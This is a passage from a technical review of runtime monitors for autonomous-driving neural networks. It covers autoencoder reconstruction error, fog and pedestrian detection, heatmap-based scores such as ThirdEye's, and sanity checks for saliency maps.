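Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, separated the effect of training from the effect of image complexity by swapping the familiar and unfamiliar classes. Their data were 40 × 40 pixel images of particle jets. Ordinary jets put most of their energy in the centre, while jets from top quarks have a more complicated, three-pronged structure. An autoencoder trained on 100,000 ordinary jets detected top-quark jets well. The same design trained on top-quark jets did worse than chance at detecting ordinary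 ones. The two AUROCs differed by 0.55. Training on top-quark jets made the network better at copying them, but ordinary jets remained easier to copy.

The network had learned to copy only the few brightest pixels, so Finke and colleagues brightened the dim ones by taking the fourth root of each value. This cut the difference between the AUROCs to 0.06, but both were only about 0.7. Even then, the autoencoder was no better at finding ordinary jets than a rule that counted non-zero pixels.

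In driving, too, a poor autoencoder can appear to be a good detector if the test images happen to be more complicated than the training images, and a perfect autoencoder would be useless because it would copy everything. A monitor that detects snow or heavy rain may therefore still miss an empty, featureless scene. Finke and colleagues recommend the swap as a routine test. For a driving monitor, that could mean training a second autoencoder on fog and checking whether it flags clear weather.

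### Does fog lower the error?

Fog is a likely example of a plain but dangerous scene. It removes so much detail that *STEREOFOG* (2023), a dataset of foggy and clear photographs of the same scenes, measures fog density by the variance of the Laplacian, which falls as an image loses sharp changes in brightness. But fog also changes the overall brightness and contrast, which may take the image outside the range of the training data.

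A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose fog of uniform density lets through a fraction *t* of the light from the scene *x* and adds a grey haze *A*:

*x*(fog) = *tx* + (1 − *t*)*A*

Let *r* be the difference between an image and its copy. For a linear autoencoder,

*r*(fog) = *t* *r*(*x*) + (1 − *t*) *r*(*A*).

If the autoencoder copies plain grey perfectly, the second term is zero and the mean squared error shrinks by a factor of *t*². Fog with *t* = 0.5 would then reduce an error of 0.038 to 0.0095, so the road would score as more ordinary in fog than in sunshine. But if plain grey has an error of 0.2, and the two differences are unrelated, the error rises to 0.25 × 0.038 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0595. The same fog can therefore lower or raise the score, depending on how well the autoencoder copies plain grey.

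The experimental evidence is also mixed. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, worked with real and simulated driving images and report that detection can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, as it did with the jets. When they corrected the reconstruction score for the complexity of the training images, the F1 score for detecting fog and darkness rose by up to 8%. This suggests that complexity distorts the score for driving images, though not enough to make fog undetectable.

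Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) got more encouraging results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a system they built in a driving simulator that automatically brakes for pedestrians in an emergency. When they gave their autoencoder the whole camera image, its error looked promising as a way to detect nightfall and heavy fog. They give no figures for this early version.

Light fog may be harder to detect. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports that one detector barely distinguished lightly fogged street photographs from clear ones, but did much better with denser fog, which also harmed the perception model more. That detector measured how common an image's features were rather than how well a network could copy the image, so the result supports the general pattern but is only weak evidence about reconstruction error. SelfOracle's error rose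 in rain, but this doesn't show that it would also rise in fog, since rain adds streaks to an image while fog removes detail.

### How averaging hides a pedestrian

Suppose an autoencoder badly copies a pedestrian who covers 200 pixels of an 80 × 160 image, which has 12,800 pixels. The squared error averages 0.2 on the pedestrian and 0.038, the typical value, everywhere else. The score is

(200 × 0.2 + 12,600 × 0.038) / 12,800 ≈ 0.041.

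The pedestrian's error is more than five times the typical value, yet the score rises by less than 0.003 and stays well below a threshold of 0.056. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared error at each pixel is at most 1, and even an error of 1 at all 200 of the pedestrian's pixels would raise the score only to 0.053, still below the threshold. With a local error of 0.2, the pedestrian would have to cover about 1,420 pixels, or 11% of the image, to reach the threshold, and by then the car may be too close to stop.

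A camera with more pixels would not help, because the pedestrian would still cover the same share of the image. Lowering the threshold to 0.040 would detect this pedestrian, but it would also trigger an alarm whenever ordinary variation in light or scenery raised the average by 0.002.

SMIRK's autoencoder was supposed to recognise objects such as cones and cubes that the pedestrian detector might mistake for people. Such an object changes only a few pixels, so when the error was computed over the whole image, the background dominated it and the scores with and without the object were too similar to be useful. The same score seemed to work for nightfall, which changes nearly every pixel.

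Averaging also treats all pixels as equally important. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in fog, illustrates the problem in a related task, removing fog from images. It compares three methods by how closely their output matches the clear original and by how well a detector then finds vehicles, and the two rankings differ. One method produced images far from the original but with strong outlines and contrast, which are useful to a detector. Pixel error is therefore not a reliable measure of whether an image has kept what the network behind the camera needs.

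### Checking the code as well as the copy

One remedy for outlier reconstruction is to look at where an input falls in the code space. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations a code *z* lies from the mean code *μ* of the training images, taking into account how the numbers in the code vary together:

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the training codes. In the two-dimensional example, with training points spread evenly along the line, the code of (1000, 1000) lies about 346 standard deviations from the mean, so the monitor would flag it. The code of (1, −1) equals the mean, so its distance is zero, but its reconstruction error is high. A monitor that checks both distance and reconstruction error would catch both points.

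Measuring how far an image's code lies from the mean of the training codes is particularly unhelpful when the training data form two clusters. The mean then lies in the gap between them, where Bouman and Heskes found mixtures of two digits with very low reconstruction errors. A model of how densely the training codes fill each region could mark the gap as empty. However, Bouman and Heskes warn that some unfamiliar images have codes close to those of normal ones. A monitor that adds either measure to reconstruction error would still miss such an image if the autoencoder copies it well.

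Memory-based autoencoders, which Gong and colleagues proposed in 2019, learn a set of typical codes during training. For each new image, the network replaces the encoder's code with a weighted average of the most similar stored codes, and the decoder receives only that average. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the average can't lie outside the range of the stored codes. If the stored codes in the example cover the line from (−5, −5) to (5, 5), the best available copy of (1000, 1000) is (5, 5), and the error is 995², or almost a million.

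The restriction also worsens the reconstruction of ordinary images, because the average discards details that the original code would have kept. Bouman and Heskes call this loss of quality severe and add that the memory makes the network considerably harder to train. An average of codes from two clusters can also still fall in the gap between them, although using only a few stored codes at a time makes this less likely.

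A normalised autoencoder deals with the problem during training. Its loss is the average error on training images minus the average error on a second set of inputs. The training program generates this second set by repeatedly moving points towards lower error, with some random noise, so they tend to end up where the network copies well. If there is no training data there, training raises the error. In the two-dimensional example, some generated points would drift along the line beyond (5, 5), and the network would learn to copy them badly.

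The network needs no extra computation in operation, but training becomes slower and less stable because the program must generate new inputs at every step and has time for only a limited search. The CMS Collaboration therefore changed the loss to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated inputs would have to move to match the training data. On simulated jets, this version trained stably and detected many kinds of unusual jet that a standard autoencoder missed. Camera images are a harder test because the search has to find the low-error regions before training can remove them, and an 80 × 160-pixel colour image has 38,400 values.

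### Correcting for complexity

A monitor can also adjust its score for how complicated an image is. One estimate of complexity is the size of the image file after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. A blank image compresses to a very small file, so its low reconstruction error no longer counts as evidence that it resembles the training data.

Likelihood regret, the method of Xiao and colleagues, needs no separate measure of complexity. It works in three steps:

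1. The trained variational autoencoder estimates the likelihood of the image.
2. An optimiser adjusts the encoder to suit this one image, while the decoder stays fixed, and estimates the likelihood again.
3. The score is the second log likelihood minus the first.

The encoder's original code for a familiar image is already close to the best one, so adjusting it improves the likelihood only a little. The improvement is larger for an unfamiliar image, because its original code is likely to be further from the best. A plain image that is easy to copy has a high likelihood both before and after the adjustment, so measuring the improvement removes much of the effect of its plainness. The decoder must stay fixed during the adjustment. When Xiao and colleagues let the optimiser change the decoder too, it could fit almost any image, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195.

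They compared the methods on the autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Corrected by PNG size | Mahalanobis distance of code | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.279 | 0.875 |
| A single uniform colour | 0.258 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.032 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
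| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.527 | 0.691 |

Correcting for file size solves the problem of blank images, but the detector then misses noise almost every time, because noise hardly compresses and the correction cancels out its poor score. The code distance does badly on everything except noise. Likelihood regret is the only method that does not fail completely on any category, but its weakest result is on photographs of scenes, the category closest to what a car's camera records. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak result to textures that resemble those of the training images.

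Likelihood regret is also slow. It took just under 0.3 seconds per image, while SelfOracle's simulator produces 10 to 12 frames per second. Faster hardware would help, or the monitor could check only every third or fourth frame. None of these corrections stops a pedestrian's reconstruction error from being lost in the average, since they still give one score to the whole image.

### Scoring part of the image

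The direct way to keep averaging from hiding a small object is to average over fewer pixels. *DOODLER* (2021) uses the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder to mark which regions of an image are unfamiliar. If a monitor divided the 80 × 160 image into 64 patches of 200 pixels, and the pedestrian exactly filled one of them, that patch would score 0.2, compared with an average of 0.041 over the whole image.

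A monitor that responds to the worst of 64 patches can raise a false alarm on any of them in every frame. If each patch exceeded its threshold in 0.1% of ordinary frames, independently of the others, about 6% of frames would cause an alarm. Neighbouring patches usually vary together, so the true figure would be lower, but the patch threshold would still have to be stricter than a threshold for a single score. Trees and signs that the autoencoder always copies badly would raise the patch threshold further.

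SMIRK avoids most of these comparisons by scoring only the area around an object that another network has already found. The radar first reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A detector called YOLOv5 then searches the camera image for pedestrians and draws a box around any it finds. The autoencoder reconstructs the contents of the box, and if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, the system treats the object as something other than a pedestrian and does not brake. Borg and colleagues tried three ways of preparing the contents of the box, and stretching them to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

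They then tested SMIRK on 158,066 images of objects within 80 m, using figures and shapes that had not appeared in training. The autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. An alarm cancels the braking, so a false alarm on a pedestrian means the car does not stop for that person. SMIRK also continues to reject any object it has rejected once, so a single high score can prevent the car from braking for that object later.

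Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved male pedestrians. The only adult man in the test images was a construction worker, while the men in the training images wore casual or business clothes. The detector recognised the worker in nearly every image, but his appearance was apparently too unusual for the autoencoder. SMIRK still met its requirement of missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.

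Cropping did not work closer than 10 m, where the errors for pedestrians and cylinders overlapped so much that Borg and colleagues switched the check off. They blame the training data, which contained few close views.

The method also depends on the detector. If YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian, it produces no box for the autoencoder to score, so the check can catch false detections but not missed objects. A controller such as DAVE-2 outputs only a steering command, so its designers would have to add a separate object detector to use this method, and that detector could itself fail in unfamiliar conditions.

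## Turning heatmaps into an alarm score

A monitor that scores heatmaps instead of camera images can give little weight to details that do not affect steering. It still has to reduce each map's thousands of values to a single number, and the formula it uses determines which changes it can detect.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The most direct heatmap is a gradient. If *f*(*x*) is the steering angle that the controller outputs for an image *x*, the heatmap's value at pixel *p* is the partial derivative

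*h*ₚ(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ₚ

This is the rate at which the angle changes as pixel *p* gets brighter and the others stay the same. Suppose a controller takes three pixels and computes *f* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0*x*₃. Its heatmap is (2, −3, 0). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the angle by 0.2, brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.3, and brightening the third has no effect. The sign shows which way the angle changes when the pixel gets brighter. A monitor mostly needs the size of the effect, so programs often take the absolute values, here (2, 3, 0).

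A real controller is not linear, so its heatmap differs from image to image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can produce the whole heatmap in one backward pass through the network. The controller needs no changes or retraining.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and it can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. Suppose the output depends on one pixel as *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*). The second term never exceeds 0.001, so the output is almost exactly *x*. But the gradient is 1 + cos(1000*x*), which can fall from 2 to 0 when the pixel's brightness changes by only 0.003. Two images that look identical to a person could therefore have very different heatmaps.

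SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages out these fluctuations. It makes *n* copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

*ĥ*(*x*) = (1 / *n*) Σ *h*(*x* + *ε*ᵢ), with each *ε*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*

Stocco and colleagues' ThirdEye uses the settings that SmoothGrad's developers suggested, 20 copies and 20% noise. It computes the maps with tf-keras-vis, an open-source toolkit in which 20% noise means *σ* is a fifth of the difference between the image's highest and lowest values. For pixels between 0 and 1, *σ* is therefore at most 0.2. In the one-pixel example, this much noise spreads the copies over many fluctuations, and the average of 20 gradients usually lies between 0.7 and 1.3. More copies would bring the average closer to 1, but each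 requires another gradient calculation.

By default, the toolkit applies steps that are not in the formula. It takes the absolute value of each copy's gradient before averaging, so a pixel whose gradient is +1 in ten copies and −1 in the other ten gets an average of 1 instead of 0. It also keeps only the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel, and then rescales the map. Stocco and colleagues do not report whether they kept these defaults, but they describe all their scores as strictly positive. This suggests that they used absolute values, because the average of a map with positive and negative gradients could easily fall below zero.

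### VisualBackProp and attention weights

VisualBackProp, a method by Bojarski and colleagues, produces a heatmap without gradients. Each convolutional layer of a controller outputs a stack of feature maps, grids that show where in the image the layer has detected particular features. VisualBackProp combines them in three steps:

1. It averages the feature maps of each layer into a single grid.
2. It enlarges the deepest layer's grid to the size of the grid before it and multiplies the two, cell by cell.
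3. It repeats the second step with each earlier layer until the result is as large as the input image.

The deep layers contain the information most relevant to the output, but at low resolution. The early layers locate edges precisely, including many that don't matter for steering. Multiplying the two grids keeps the places where both are active. If a lane edge has a value of 0.8 in an early grid and 0.5 in a deep one, the product is 0.4. A cloud edge with values of 0.8 and 0 has a product of 0, so it disappears.

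VisualBackProp needs only the feature maps that the controller already computes while steering. Chen and colleagues chose it for their 2019 monitor because it is about ten times faster than comparable methods. However, it leaves out the fully connected layers, which turn features into a steering command. If two controllers had the same convolutional layers but different final layers, their VisualBackProp maps would be identical even if one controller ignored the lane edges entirely, while their gradient maps would differ.

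Attention weights in transformers provide a third kind of map. An image transformer divides its input into patches and computes weights that determine how much information each patch receives from each of the others. The network already computes these weights to produce its output, so a monitor can read them without extra work. ThirdEye's heatmaps are gradients, although Stocco and colleagues call them attention maps. DAVE-2 has no attention layers.

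The attention weights for one patch always add up to 1, so with 100 patches their average is 0.01 for every image. A monitor that used this average as its score could never raise an alarm. The score would have to measure how the weights are distributed or how they change over time.

### Two monitors from 2019

Chen and colleagues were among the first to use heatmaps in a driving monitor. They computed a VisualBackProp map for each image and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the map. They expected that in an unfamiliar scene the controller would not detect the features it had learned, so the map would be garbled and the autoencoder would reconstruct it poorly.

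They first checked that the maps depend on what the controller has learned. They trained one network on images with the correct steering angles and another on the same kind of images with random angles. Only the first network's map highlighted the edges of the road.

For the main experiment, they used real driving images from Mountain View as the familiar data and images from a model car on an indoor track as the unfamiliar data. They tested 500 images of each kind with three combinations of input and error measure:

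| Input to the autoencoder | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Mean squared error | Blurry copies of both kinds of image, with little separation |
| VisualBackProp map | Mean squared error | Better separation |
| VisualBackProp map | Structural similarity | Clearest separation |

With the last combination, the average similarity between a map and its copy was about 0.7 for the road images and almost 0 for the indoor ones. The monitor classified every indoor image as novel. Training on the indoor track and testing on the road gave comparable results.

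The first two rows differ only in the input, so they show that heatmaps helped. Chen and colleagues go further and call the maps necessary, but they did not try structural similarity on camera images. That combination might also have separated the two kinds of image well.

In a second, harder experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the road images and computed new heatmaps. The maps became visibly noisy but still showed the lane markings. Mean squared error could not distinguish the noisy maps from those of clean images. Structural similarity could, but the gap was smaller than the one between the road and the indoor track.

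Both experiments measure how well the monitor detects a change in the images. Chen and colleagues say they do not try to determine whether the steering angle is correct, since a controller may steer well in an unfamiliar scene.

In the same year, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang trained a second network to predict the controller's steering error from its VisualBackProp map. Such a network can learn that some unusual maps are harmless and that some ordinary-looking ones accompany large errors, which an autoencoder trained only on ordinary maps cannot learn.

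The second network needs examples of errors, which is a drawback because a well-trained controller makes few large errors on its own training images. The designer has to collect more examples, and the second network may fail on kinds of error missing from them. It also predicts only the steering error on a single image, rather than misbehaviour.

### ThirdEye's three scores

ThirdEye (2022) returned to learning from nominal driving alone. Stocco and colleagues illustrate the idea with two heatmaps. During nominal driving, the strongest values form two clusters along the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, some of the strongest values are still on the road, but many are in the background. ThirdEye has three ways to turn this difference into a score. In the formulas, *h*ₜ is the heatmap at time *t*, with width *W*, height *H* and *C* channels, and each sum runs over every position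 (*i*, *j*) in every channel *c*.

The heatmap average is the mean intensity of one map:

*h̄*ₜ = (1 / *WHC*) Σ *h*ₜ[*i*][*j*][*c*]

Stocco and colleagues expect high values concentrated on a few regions in good driving, and scattered, weaker values in bad driving.

The heatmap derivative compares each map with the previous one:

∇*h*ₜ = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*h*ₜ[*i*][*j*][*c*] − *h*ₜ₋₁[*i*][*j*][*c*])

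The idea is that a controller whose heatmap changes often may be unsure what to respond to.

The heatmap reconstruction loss is the mean squared error of an autoencoder that has learned to copy nominal heatmaps. If *h′*ₜ is its copy of *h*ₜ, the score is

(1 / *WHC*) Σ (*h*ₜ[*i*][*j*][*c*] − *h′*ₜ[*i*][*j*][*c*])²

The variational autoencoder compresses each heatmap to two numbers, so it can describe little more than a typical heatmap and two main ways heatmaps vary, such as a shift to the left or right on a bend. It will therefore copy most of the fine detail badly, even in ordinary maps, and an alarm requires an error clearly above that usual level. The monitor also shares the weaknesses of other autoencoders. For example, if the controller stopped responding to the image altogether, its raw heatmap would be blank, and the autoencoder might copy the blank map too well to trigger an alarm.

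*ADS Testing with Attention* (Prazeres, 2023), a dissertation written alongside the ThirdEye project, also describes a reconstructor that predicts the current heatmap from several preceding ones, whereas ThirdEye's variational autoencoder reconstructs one map at a time. Such a predictor would be sensitive to change, as the derivative is, but would also model which changes are normal, such as those at the start of a bend.

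### What the derivative measures

The derivative formula has a problem. It adds up the differences with their signs, and a sum of differences equals the difference of the sums:

∇*h*ₜ = *h̄*ₜ − *h̄*ₜ₋₁

The score is therefore the change in mean intensity since the previous frame. It doesn't show where in the image the change happened. If some pixels gain as much influence as others lose, the score is zero, even if the two maps look very different.

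The alternative is to take the absolute value of each pixel's difference before averaging. The table compares the two versions on invented 2 × 2-pixel maps.

| Change between two maps | Signed score | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| A value of 0.8 jumps from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the other pixels are 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels rise from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All four pixels fall from 0.3 to 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

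In the first row, one pixel changes by −0.8 and another by +0.8. The absolute differences add up to 1.6, or 0.4 per pixel, but the signed differences cancel, so a signed score misses the kind of change that Stocco and colleagues want to detect. As the last row shows, a signed score would also miss a sudden loss of intensity if the alarm sounds only above a threshold.

The signed version also conflicts with the rest of ThirdEye's design. Stocco and colleagues justify fitting a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, by stating that the nominal scores are strictly positive. But signed differences can't all be positive on a closed track. Over a complete lap they add up to the final mean intensity minus the initial one, which is close to zero if the car returns to where it started.

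Combining scores in windows would hide this problem in some cases. The maximum of ten signed differences is nearly always positive, because the intensity rarely falls ten times in a row. But when the differences are averaged, rises and falls can cancel out. Suppose the mean intensity in five successive frames is 0.10, 0.14, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.10. The signed differences are 0.04, −0.05, 0.03 and −0.02, which average 0, while their absolute values average 0.035. ThirdEye's designers tested both the maximum and the mean, and many of the signed means would have been zero or negative.

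A later paper supports the absolute version. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) say they adopt ThirdEye's derivative, and they print it with absolute differences. Two of them, Stocco and d'Amorim, also worked on ThirdEye. The signed formula appears again in the slides by Stocco and colleagues and in the dissertation by Prazeres, but both largely repeat the original paper, so they may be repeating a misprint. ThirdEye most likely used absolute differences, but only the program that computed the scores could settle the question.

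The derivative was one of ThirdEye's two best scores, so whether it was absolute or signed affects what the experiments mean. If it was absolute, the results support the idea that an unstable heatmap precedes failure, but if it was signed, they show only that sudden increases in mean intensity precede failure.

Even the absolute version has sources of error. Lane markings move across the image as the car drives, so the heatmap changes while the controller is working perfectly, probably more so on bends. The score also depends on the frame rate. The scene changes less between frames at 30 frames per second than at 10, so a threshold set at one rate would not suit the other.

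SmoothGrad draws new random noise for every frame, so its heatmaps differ even when the image stays the same. Suppose the gradient at each pixel varies between noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 20 copies then has a standard deviation of about 0.022, and two heatmaps of the same image differ by about 0.025 per pixel on average. A frozen camera would therefore produce a score of about 0.025, not zero. The nominal scores contain the same random variation, so it need not cause extra false alarms, but it can mask small real changes.

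With absolute differences, the three scores respond to different events. The table below assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs familiar heatmaps well and unfamiliar ones badly.

| Event | Average | Derivative | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest values move from the lane edges to the trees and stay there | Little change | High during the move, then normal | High |
| The strongest values flicker between the left and right lane edges | Little change | High | Low if both maps are familiar |
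| The whole map slowly becomes more intense | High | Low | High if such maps are unfamiliar |

### Why weaker heatmaps could raise the average

Stocco and colleagues expect weaker heatmap values during bad driving, which should lower the heatmap average. They also write in their introduction that the scores decrease before a failure. ThirdEye, however, raises an alarm when a score is above the threshold. This makes sense for the derivative and the reconstruction loss, because high values indicate unusual maps, but it seems backwards for the average.

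Both could still be true if the values become weaker but cover more of the image. The mean intensity is the share of active pixels multiplied by their average value. If 10% of the pixels have a value of 0.8 and the rest are 0, the mean is 0.08. If 50% have a value of 0.2 instead, the mean rises to 0.10.

Rescaling could have the same effect. By default, tf-keras-vis subtracts the lowest value in each map from every pixel and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values. Every map then runs from 0 to about 1, unless all its values are equal. This removes the overall strength of the gradients, so a map whose values are all halved looks the same as before. The average now measures how much of the image has an influence close to that of the strongest pixel, as three invented maps of 100 pixels show:

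| Values in the map | Mean before rescaling | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 10 pixels at 0.8, the rest at 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Weak and scattered: 10 pixels at 0.1, 40 at 0.05, the rest at 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Widespread: 50 pixels at 0.2, the rest at 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The second map has much weaker values and a lower mean than the first, but after rescaling, its mean is three times as high. If ThirdEye used the default setting, scattered values would raise the average, and it would be correct to raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. In the experiments, the heatmap average predicted most failures when ThirdEye used the maximum in each window, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

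Rescaling also has the drawback that one pixel can change the values of all the others, because the highest value sets the scale for the whole map. In a map with a minimum of 0, if the strongest pixel's gradient doubles and the rest stay the same, all the other rescaled values halve. The average falls and the absolute derivative jumps, although only one pixel has become more influential.

A designer who does not know whether the average will rise or fall could set two thresholds and raise an alarm for unusually low or high values. Each threshold would have to be stricter to keep the same false alarm rate. With a 5% target, for example, each could allow 2.5%.

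### Using the derivative to find difficult roads

XMutant uses the heatmap derivative before the controller goes into operation, to find roads on which it fails. The tool starts with a road that the controller can drive and changes its shape step by step until the car leaves it. A series of control points along the centre line defines the road. In each round, the tool goes through the following steps:

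1. DAVE-2 drives the road in the Udacity simulator, and the tool computes a heatmap for every camera frame.
2. The tool calculates the absolute derivative for each pair of consecutive maps and averages it over the section of road that follows each control point.
3. It picks one control point at random, with a higher probability for sections with a higher average.
4. It moves that point to the left or right by half the width of the road, and the car drives again.

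The tool can choose the direction in step 4 by comparing the left and right halves of the heatmaps. One setting moves the point towards the half with the higher intensity, another moves it the opposite way, and a third chooses at random. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues tried each setting with heatmaps from SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, which Stocco and colleagues had ruled out for ThirdEye, arguing that it does not work with networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

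They generated 60 random roads and discarded five on which the unmodified controller already failed. They compared XMutant with DeepJanus, an existing test generator that chooses the control point and the direction at random. Each tool had up to 30 rounds per road. XMutant found up to 27% more failures than DeepJanus within 15 rounds, and found failures up to twice as fast.

This is some evidence that the derivative identifies places where the controller is close to its limits. If it were unrelated to the difficulty of the road, choosing control points by derivative should do no better than choosing them at random. However, the figures are the best results from several settings, and some settings also used the heatmaps to choose the direction, so the derivative may not account for the whole improvement.

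Test generation also tolerates more error than monitoring. XMutant only has to rank the sections of one road, and a poor choice adds one more simulated drive. A monitor has to decide whether a score is high enough for an alarm. At the start of each search, the car had just driven the section with the highest derivative without leaving the road, so a monitor with a threshold below that score would have raised a false alarm.

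## Whether a heatmap shows what drives the controller

A heatmap monitor can offer more than a camera-image monitor only if its maps depend on the controller, which is hard to judge by looking at them. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would highlight the lane markings in most road images without using a controller. If a heatmap method worked in much the same way, its maps would change with the scenery but not when a faulty controller replaced a good one.

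### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and computes a new heatmap for the same image. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change. The second test trains another network on images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

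They applied the tests to several image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the output with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially when the labels were random |
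| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU unit on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Guided BackProp by Grad-CAM | Failed |

SmoothGrad matters most here because ThirdEye uses it. Adebayo and colleagues do not include SmoothGrad in their short list of methods that passed, but they report that its maps changed in the same way as the plain gradient's.

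One of the failures involved a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Like a steering controller, it outputs a number. Guided BackProp's heatmap looked virtually the same after all the network's weights were randomized.

This can happen in a very small network that sums the outputs of one convolutional layer of ReLU units. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are on. In a uniform part of the image, the units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of which units are on differs, so the edge appears in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

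Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail the tests are unsuitable for tasks such as finding outliers, which is what a heatmap monitor is used to do. Chen and colleagues had run a version of the second test by training a steering network on random angles, and VisualBackProp passed. But VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, so it would fail a version of the first test that randomised only those layers.

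### What later work corrected

The results of these tests depend partly on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains no other object, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the network had to ignore something prominent. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp's map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both halves. The method's earlier failure may have come partly from the choice of images. Images of an empty road have the same problem as the digits, because the lane edges are both the strongest edges in the image and what a controller should respond to.

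Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further flaws in the test. One is how it compares maps. It often uses the structural similarity index, which falls close to zero when two maps have no covariance. Two maps of unrelated random noise have no covariance, so a method that returned random numbers would appear to respond strongly to the change of weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and SmoothGrad's averaged gradients do to a lesser degree, which helps both methods in the test.

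The other flaw is that randomising from the output layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so an accurate map should be dark there both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. An accurate map should therefore change only to a limited extent.

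Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches with the highest heatmap values and measured how far the network's output fell. On this test, Guided BackProp did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the earlier ranking. They still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check, but not as a way to rank methods that pass it.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies before comparing them, and randomises the network from the input layer up. With less noise in the maps, the gradient and SmoothGrad changed less than before, so they scored worse. Another version avoids comparing maps directly. It measures the complexity ξ of a map by the entropy of its histogram and calculates

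(ξ after randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

A larger increase is better because the map of a fully random network should contain less information. In this version, Guided BackProp ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Every method's map changed at least somewhat, so all of them passed the yes-or-no check, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

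Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer, randomising the layers from the top down, and *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods, treats a map that persists after randomisation as a sign of an unreliable method.

The SmoothGrad maps that ThirdEye uses do depend on the network's weights, but the 2018 ranking is no reason to prefer them to Guided BackProp's maps. Randomising a whole network also changes it far more than the faults in a typical mutant, which can still drive. A map could therefore pass the randomisation test and still barely change in response to a small fault that eventually takes the car off the road.

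### Changing the game instead of the pixels

A heatmap can depend on the network and still give a false impression of why the network acts as it does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined this problem in networks that learn to play video games, usually called agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on heatmaps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

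They then tested three such explanations with Toybox, which has versions of several Atari games whose state researchers can change. Moving a wall of bricks in Toybox produces an image that could appear in the game, whereas heatmap methods usually alter or blur pixels in ways that could never occur in play.

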